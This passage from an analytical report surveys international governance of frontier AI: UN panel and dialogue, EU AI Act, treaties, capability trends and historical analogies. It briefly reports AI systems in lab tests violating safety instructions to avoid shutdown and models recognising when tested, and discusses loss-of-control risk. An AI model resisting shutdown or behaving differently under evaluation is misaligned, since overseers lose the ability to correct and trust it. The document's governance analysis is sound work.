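Governments have already tried several of these approaches on frontier AI. They have set up a scientific panel, agreed voluntary codes and, in the EU, made safety duties a condition of market access. Rhodes and Kemp could fairly call the development of advanced AI "ungoverned" in 2019, but many institutions now work on governing it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred such institutions, with no hierarchy among them. Very few of them can require anything of a company that builds frontier models, and most leave out military AI.

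### The UN's panel and its dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. It created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments, companies, scientists and campaign groups. The panel summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

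The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States could not block the panel, which has two American members, but many of the companies whose models the panel has to assess are American.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. It also finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, though the panel could not say how large that danger is. The panel's first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

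The UN panel works much faster than the IPCC, partly because governments do not have to approve the UN panel's text. IPCC assessments take six or seven years. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they wanted governments to have some say over the panel and that richer countries refused. The founding resolution also let the panel write its own rules of procedure. As with the proposed panel on antimicrobial resistance, governments may find the UN panel's conclusions easy to ignore.

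The UN Scientific Panel on AI can only advise, so a reputation for independence matters a great deal. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, doubt that the panel has shown it is independent. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts, and has published no declarations of members' interests. By Oweke's count, four members work mainly for big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues also say that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence about what the models can do. The panel can hardly avoid that while companies control access to the models, but it could easily publish its members' interests.

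The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at over 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives over 3,000 people and 163 countries. The outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, not a text that governments had negotiated. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which views were converging:

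- AI has great promise, but governments must weigh it against the risks;
- poorer countries need computing power, data and skills;
- governments must protect human rights, and children in particular;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four deals specifically with catastrophic harm. The meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to connect existing initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea but acknowledges that it cannot bind the United States or China. The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

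### A treaty, some clubs and a regional law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Governments that join must manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

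The exemptions leave out much of frontier AI risk. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Members must apply its duties to public authorities, but may choose other appropriate measures for private companies.

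The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. In 2023, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers through the Hiroshima Process. It asks companies to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. Companies can report through the OECD on how they follow the code, but neither the principles nor the code is legally binding.

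Nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members compare methods and run joint tests. The institutes have more technical expertise than most international bodies, but they generally need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models itself, order them to withdraw a model from the EU market and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model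 in the EU, wherever the company is based.

According to another Chatham House analysis, other governments have not copied the Act the way the EU hoped they would. The Act can still influence foreign companies.

The table shows which harms fall within each body's work, however weak its powers. The last two rows are older arms treaties.

| Body or instrument | Power | Biological or cyber attack | Military use | Accidents | Loss of control |
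|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Advise | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue | Convene | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Bind, once in force | Indirectly | No | Yes | Indirectly |
| OECD | Advise, set voluntary standards | Indirectly | No | Yes | In one principle |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Set voluntary standards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network of national institutes | Advise on testing | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
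| EU AI Act | Bind, inspect | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Convene; bind through protocols | No | Autonomous weapons | No | No |
| BWC | Bind | Biological only | Biological only | No | No |

### Biological and cyber attacks

International law covers people who use AI models in attacks more fully than it covers the models themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from making such weapons. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention requires its members to make hacking a crime. These arrangements have gaps, mostly in enforcement.

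When a company decides whether to release a model, no worldwide body has the task of checking how much the model would help an attacker. The UN panel describes how an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Developers restricted access to such models in 2026, but they set their own thresholds for doing so, and the panel notes that there is no standard evaluation or outside verification. A developer that instead publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can do almost nothing afterwards to prevent misuse.

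The panel's mandate also covers only part of the biological problem. The panel may study how AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not how AI could help a military programme. Military programmes fall under the BWC, whose members have not yet agreed on a scientific body of their own.

### Military use

The laws of war apply to weapons that use AI, as they do to all weapons. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it. But each government reviews its own weapons, and no international body inspects the results.

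On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion at the UN's conventional weapons talks in Geneva, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

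A body now has the task of drafting rules on autonomous weapons, so that gap is smaller than it was. But even strong rules would leave out much military AI. A model that recommends targets for an officer to approve, or plans a cyber operation, is not obviously an autonomous weapon. Governments said very little at the Global Dialogue about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace or security, according to EJIL: Talk!. This is unsurprising, because they had excluded military AI from the Dialogue's mandate.

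### Accidents with deployed systems

Some accidents have an obvious owner. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for aircraft, and these still apply if an aircraft uses AI. Accidents involving general-purpose models are harder to assign to one institution because hospitals, banks and power companies may all use the same model, so a single fault could appear in all of them.

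The EU requires reports of serious incidents, but its rules cover only its own market. The OECD keeps a public database of incidents but cannot make anyone report them. AI has no equivalent of the WHO's reporting rules, and no government has a general duty to warn others when a frontier model causes a serious accident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assessed governments' readiness as of 31 August, lists cross-border notification and joint exercises among the capabilities needed for catastrophic risks, and finds that gaps remain.

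In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a minimum set of compatible arrangements by 2027. Chatham House thinks these could include shared terms and incident reports. This would be a modest step, because governments would exchange information but give no one power over developers. Companies and security agencies may still not want to reveal weaknesses that attackers could use.

### Loss of human control

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct it or shut it down. The UN panel reports that some systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel can assess this risk, and the national institutes can study it. The G7, in its code, asks companies to look for some of the warning signs. Loss of control is also one of four main systemic risks in the EU's code of practice, which companies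 can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

No international body outside the EU can inspect a developer for this danger or order it to stop. The EU's power is less certain before release, because the Act exempts research and development on models not yet on the market. A company might use its most capable model internally for months, and it is unclear how far the Act applies during that time. This is the largest gap, because the company could lose control of the model before anyone outside knew it existed.

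A mandate alone would not be enough. If states created an inspectorate tomorrow, it could check a company's security and records, but it could not establish that a model would stay under control. The panel calls verifying that an AI system works as intended an "open challenge", and some models can recognise when someone is testing them.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed international principles under which humans would always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, and although the G20 includes both the United States and China, it has no inspectors and cannot make binding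 law.

### What the published mappings count

To measure the coverage of AI risks more systematically, the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, as they stood on 23 March 2026. The documents came from an archive kept by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Every document got a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 types of risk, where 1 meant no mention and 3 required clear references and at least several sentences of description (*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, 2026). For a pilot with over 950 documents, the researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*).

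The most widely covered risks included security vulnerabilities, governance failures, privacy, and lack of robustness or transparency. Among the least covered were the welfare of AI systems, interactions between multiple AI agents, and the concentration of power. The risk types closest to weapons and loss of control were in neither group. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that most of the documents are American, many are only proposals, and the model tended to mark risks as covered when they were not. The score also measures how much a document discusses a risk, so a failed bill can score as highly as a law enforced by inspectors.

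Guey and colleagues coded 15 international instruments by their membership, aims and structure. They gave one point each for a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. The EU AI Act scored 5, the Council of Europe convention and the OECD principles scored 4 each, and the UN panel and Dialogue, coded together, scored 3. WAICO, an organisation that China proposed in July 2025, scored 1. The bodies most concerned with rights and safety tended to have narrow memberships, while those open to every state put more weight on development. The index combines rights with safety, so readers cannot tell from it which bodies deal with catastrophic harm.

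The UN panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, mostly used by companies, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on a book about AI governance, describes the international response as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". The three counts use different units and cannot be added together, but none suggests a shortage of documents.

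### Do national laws and company rules fill the space?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic efforts rather than international ones, because international institutions are fraying and private governance organisations work across borders more easily than governments do. The industry's concentration in two countries supports this view. The UN panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The US and Chinese governments could therefore regulate most frontier developers without a treaty.

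Tucker and colleagues also think the UN panel undervalues laws already in force, including the EU AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. They describe how, in June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. They reasonably treat this as a warning about arbitrary government action, since officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion. But the directive was also a stronger measure than any international body could have taken.

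But such powers reach only some developers. An American order cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and it does not bind a Chinese laboratory. The EU has little power over a company that stays out of its market. Company frameworks bind only the companies that write them, and those companies can change them. Frontier development may also spread beyond two countries. The panel lists open models from Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, though not all of these are at the frontier.

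Even where national authorities have power, they often depend on what developers tell them. Chatham House notes that the £100 million Britain first committed to its AI institute over two years was less than major laboratories spend in a week. Most countries have no such institute and no frontier developer to regulate, although an accident or attack could still harm them. On balance, national law is the strongest current control over the largest developers, but it gives other countries no right to inspect them or to object before a model's release. The United States and China would have to agree to create such a right. Chatham House thinks the United States sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate itself, and that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights.

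## What the earlier cases predict for frontier AI, and where the comparison fails

Governments usually began dealing with the older hazards through talks, expert advice and domestic rules, and rarely through anything as ambitious as outside inspection. If they treat frontier AI the same way, certain steps should follow in a recognisable order, even if the United States and China never agree to let outsiders inspect their AI developers.

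### Five predictions

Five patterns in the earlier cases are specific enough to test on AI. In the table, a "worldwide rule" means one that governments negotiate in a forum open to all states, so the EU's law and the Council of Europe's convention don't count.

| Prediction | What would prove it wrong | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panels and dialogues come well before binding worldwide rules | The UN General Assembly opens negotiations on a binding frontier AI treaty before the end of 2028 | Begun: the UN has a panel and a Dialogue but no treaty talks |
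| The first binding worldwide rules cover a subject that an existing treaty can absorb | A general treaty on frontier AI takes effect before any binding AI rules under an older treaty | Begun: experts have until late 2028 to draft rules on autonomous weapons |
| National or EU licensing comes before any international regulator | A worldwide body can inspect or stop developers before the United States, China or the EU requires licences for frontier models | Partly true: some governments have binding rules |
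| New bodies promise not to disturb old ones | Governments create an AI body that can overrule existing regulators; the next text to check is the Manchester Compact in 2027 | Begun, in a mild form |
| A shock changes national policy more than international mandates | A worldwide body gains binding powers over developers within two years of a major AI disaster | Untested |

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted in March 2024 that a scientific body would come soonest and collective security measures would be hardest. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel seventeen months later. The paper deserves some credit for this, whereas predicting now that panels come first deserves little because the panel already exists. The timing of any treaty is still open. Governments took eleven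 years to get from their first working group on the high seas to a decision to negotiate, so treaty talks on AI by 2028 would be a surprise.

The Council of Europe's convention complicates the second prediction. It is a new text on AI in general, and it could become binding before experts finish their work on autonomous weapons. It doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, because it isn't worldwide and it excludes defence. But if it takes effect first, binding international law on AI will not have started with weapons.

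The weapons talks could also disappoint. The Carnegie Endowment thought in 2024 that a treaty to ban or severely limit autonomous weapons was unrealistic and governments had a better chance of agreeing on how the existing laws of war apply. Governments have since agreed to draft rules. If the text is voluntary, that judgement will have held up, and the first binding worldwide rules will have to come from somewhere else.

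The comparison with licensing only partly holds, because a licence is strictly permission given in advance. A satellite operator needs the FCC's approval before launch. Neither the European Commission's power to withdraw a model nor the American export order against Anthropic works this way.

Governments promised that the high seas treaty would not interfere with the fisheries bodies. For AI, the strongest existing authorities are national regulators and defence ministries, so a similar promise would stop an international body from overruling them. Governments did not need one to protect their armed forces from the UN panel and Dialogue, because they had excluded military AI from both mandates.

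A fair test of the last prediction needs a disaster that kills perhaps a hundred people or more and in which AI undoubtedly played a part. The best counterexample is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created in April 2009, during the financial crisis, to develop common standards for large banks that work across borders. The Carnegie Endowment cites it as evidence that such bodies often follow crises. But the board is informal and rests on a memorandum of understanding, and the Bank for International Settlements houses and funds it. A similar board for AI would fit the prediction, because governments would gain a forum but keep the binding powers for themselves.

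### Treaties that take years and a technology that doubles in months

These predictions concern the order of events, but the timing may matter more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.

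Among the six older hazards, the shortest delay with firm dates at both ends is the 15 months from the first official warning about ocean fertilisation to the non-binding resolution of 2008. At one doubling every 3.6 months, task length would double about 4.2 times in that period, to 18 times its starting value. The longest delay is the wait for a binding text on space debris, which has lasted 33 years so far, or 110 doublings at the same rate.

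The division only measures how many times the horizon would double at its present pace while diplomats kept to their usual timetable. The second figure makes no sense as a forecast. Even the 65 doublings that would fit into the nineteen and a half years before the high seas treaty would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person about four quadrillion years, and the trend will end or lose its meaning long before then. AI also doesn't become twice as dangerous each time the horizon doubles, and governments need not be as slow about AI as they were about debris.

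It is more informative over short periods. The task length would double 3.3 times in twelve months, so it would grow about tenfold between one yearly report of the UN panel and the next. During the two years that experts have for drafting rules on autonomous weapons, it would grow about a hundredfold. A fixed list of dangerous AI capabilities written at the start of such talks could easily be out of date by the end. A list that members can extend later, like the one in the 2013 amendment on ocean fertilisation, would be safer.

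The doublings are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from two minutes to half an hour, difficulty rose almost regularly with task length.

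The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete METR's tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 10 per cent error in either direction would put the 15-month delay at between 3.8 and 4.6 doublings. The time horizons were much less certain. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it.

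A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improved as quickly as on benchmarks, it would lag by about a year and a half. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This matters more than the gap, because the estimated lag assumes equal rates of improvement.

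Evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers. Governments would therefore be negotiating about a technology whose rate of progress they cannot check for themselves.

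### What the failure to ban gain-of-function research implies

Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have drawn a gloomy lesson from pathogen research. Many of their colleagues hoped that governments would act on AI after a "warning shot", a disaster that alarms people without ending everything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing online as So8res (2022), argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that Covid-19 had already tested this hope.

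So8res saw little reason to expect governments to restrain AI, because they had failed at the easier task of banning gain-of-function research worldwide, even straight after a pandemic that killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments often fund biological laboratories themselves, so they could stop risky experiments by withholding the money, and only a few researchers would object. The economic forces behind AI are far larger, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

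So8res also answered two hopeful replies. One was that AI might need only small or imprecise government measures, an argument So8res found hard to understand. The other was that sensible advisers would be more senior by the time of a later crisis. So8res accepted that this was possible, but said anyone relying on it has to explain why those advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than they were in 2021.

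In the discussion below the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Covid-19 is just one example, and that a government can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one. A commenter called Mau gave the example of nuclear weapons, which have spread very slowly even though governments had much stronger reasons to build them than to enhance viruses. The history supports Mau. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15 to 25 nations might have the bomb by the 1970s. Dozens of states could have built or acquired one, but only ten have, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal.

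Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out why that success may be hard to repeat. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from others, and they could pressure the smaller states that depended on them for protection. Chemical weapons were easier to give up because major armies no longer found them very useful. Advanced AI is useful and very profitable, so governments and companies have more reason to keep developing it.

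The reply still weakens the original argument a good deal. Failure at an easier task is evidence about a harder one only if both are difficult for similar reasons. The pandemic produced no ban partly because nobody has established that research caused it, which is a reason specific to that case. An AI disaster might have a clearer cause, but one commenter expected people to blame a reckless chief executive instead of the technology. Others thought a warning shot would mainly change how AI companies behave, which could help even if governments did nothing.

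The post is also partly out of date. So8res wrote in 2022 that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", but the United States has since stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It did so more than five years after the pandemic began, and there is no international equivalent. Governments can evidently act at home after such a shock, even if slowly, but the post's pessimism about worldwide coordination still looks justified.

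Another commenter drew a worse possibility from the 1930s, which is that a warning about AI could make a government want to have the powerful technology first. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that an atomic bomb was feasible, and with Einstein's help the warning reached western governments, which took it seriously and built the bomb.

### Few developers, but they are rivals

Frontier AI is in some ways easier to control than the older hazards, because the most capable models come from few developers and need scarce equipment. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that those two countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan account for over 90 per cent of the design and production of specialised chips. By contrast, laboratories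 in dozens of countries study dangerous viruses, and farms around the world use antibiotics. A government that wanted to limit frontier AI would at least know which companies and chip factories to start with.

In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) think that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. They leave aside whether other countries would see it as legitimate. The high seas treaty, by comparison, could not take effect until sixty states had ratified it.

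AI also has political attention that ocean fertilisation never had. The Carnegie Endowment notes that 28 nations took part in the first AI safety summit in 2023, and that the United States and China both signed the summit's declaration. Prime ministers now make proposals about AI, whereas scientific advisers and junior diplomats would have handled such proposals for most of the six hazards. This attention makes it harder for a government to pretend ignorance of the danger. However, a government that treats AI as a national security matter may mostly worry about falling behind, as one of So8res's commenters observed.

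The obstacles are also large, and the first is money. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments only two. Public funders could stop much of the world's gain-of-function research by withdrawing grants, but most AI developers rely on investors and customers. A government that restricts them gives up tax revenue and, perhaps, a lead over other countries. Governments had nothing comparable at stake in the first talks on ocean fertilisation.

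Military rivalry makes concentration less of an advantage, because the two countries that would have to agree are the ones that most distrust each other. Controls on chips are the best tool for limiting AI development, since chips are the easiest part of AI to control. But the United States has used these controls to slow China down, and they are one of the main grievances between the two governments. According to Roberts and colleagues, a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that the controls had damaged the prospects for cooperation.

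Inspectors would also lack a clear line between peaceful and harmful uses of AI. A nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can distinguish a power program from a weapons program. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no such boundary, because the same system might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve toxin. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar difficulty with viruses.

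Fast change could remove the advantage of concentration altogether. Klyman and Piliero noted that, when they wrote, anyone could download many models only one generation behind the best and cheaply remove the safeguards. Vermeer warns that controlling hardware may not work if people can eventually build dangerous models with ordinary computers. Governments would have to negotiate before then, while the frontier is still expensive to reach, and the older cases give little reason to think they would hurry.

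Of the six hazards, space debris is probably the closest match to frontier AI. A few countries launch most satellites, the industry is large and growing, and armed forces depend on it. National licensing has produced useful debris rules without a treaty, and it may do the same for AI. But the debris case is poor evidence that having few developers leads their governments to reach an agreement.

The ozone case supports the hopeful view somewhat better, but the few companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes. An AI developer told to stop building more capable models would have nothing equivalent to sell, though it could much more easily accept a rule that required only better security or testing.

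### What studies of historical analogies recommend

Vermeer looks for models of AI governance in the history of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He compares their dangers, their military and civilian uses, the cost of entering the field, and whether anyone can control a physical part of the technology. The right model depends on what kind of AI emerges. If AI is dangerous, costly to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, it might suit a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. If the risks are small, private bodies could set standards, much as they do for the internet.

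Dangerous AI that is cheap to build is the hardest case, and earlier attempts to control encryption went badly. For two decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined foreign users got it anyway, American companies lost business, and the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that lasted for years. Governments that try to stop people from copying model weights could have the same problems, because weights, like encryption software, are just data.

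Vermeer sees some hope for voluntary restraint in the history of genetic engineering, but only under certain conditions. In the 1970s scientists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and the research resumed. The group was fairly small and the questions were mostly technical. Agreement was much weaker once scientists could edit human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations, and later went to prison.

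Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without a consensus on the risks. His main example is the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which even many of its signatories ignored. He thinks an incident that made the danger obvious might change this, but that a pause would still need a trusted organisation that could turn the alarm into rules. He is slightly more hopeful about warning shots than So8res is.

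Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five international security arrangements: the IAEA, the START nuclear treaties, the chemical weapons agency (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. Their main lesson is that an agreement needs a way to check compliance. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people while the Soviet Union belonged to the convention, and other countries learned its extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The OPCW, by contrast, can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice, and only a three-quarters vote of its executive council can stop them.

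They also found weaknesses in the stronger arrangements. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus and have no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia has been able to hold up changes to the lists of controlled goods. The START treaties avoided that problem by having only two parties, but Russia halted inspections under the latest one in 2022. The IAEA and the OPCW can report a violation but must leave serious enforcement to the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria after Syria used chemical weapons. A treaty between the United States and China would need few signatures, but it might last only while the two governments got on well enough to keep it.

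These studies mostly examine arrangements that governments managed to create, whereas no institution owned the six older hazards. Someone who reads only about the IAEA and the OPCW may therefore overestimate how easily states create inspectorates, and someone who reads only about the hazards may underestimate it. The security agreements are more useful for designing an inspectorate, and the six hazards for judging how long governments might go without one.

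Klyman and Piliero prefer limiting what governments do with AI to containing the technology. One precedent they use is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres. A similar agreement on AI could require warnings about accidents or the start of a large training run. They also favour the rule in space law that makes states responsible for their companies, though it led to no claim after the 2009 satellite collision. Early warning seems more promising, since governments could adopt it without agreeing on which models are too dangerous.

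Roberts and colleagues and the Carnegie Endowment both prefer building on existing institutions to founding one central authority. They argue that AI raises too many different problems for a single body and that the major powers disagree about most of them. Roberts and colleagues point out that the IAEA dates from 1957 but gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968. They expect better results from improving the links between existing bodies, with the OECD supplying expert advice until something more representative is available. The Carnegie Endowment is more open to new institutions where none exists, but it too expects governments to adapt old ones more often than they create new ones.

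Much has changed since 2024. The UN panel has made the OECD less necessary as a stopgap, although Roberts and colleagues had doubted that a UN body was viable. The EU can now enforce its AI law, which was still new or in draft when these studies appeared. The Carnegie Endowment called the danger from superintelligent AI hypothetical, and Vermeer thought that descriptions of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear war plans. The UN panel later reported that systems had resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. That gives governments something more concrete to discuss, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

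The case for strengthening existing institutions still holds fairly well after these changes, because governments have added bodies without putting any of them in charge. Its weak point is the precedent Roberts and colleagues cite, climate policy, where governments turned to national pledges and local action after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009. They admit that this shift came only after decades of failure. The response to antimicrobial resistance is closer to what they recommend, since the four agencies kept their separate mandates and worked on coordination, but there is little sign so far that they have slowed the spread of resistance.
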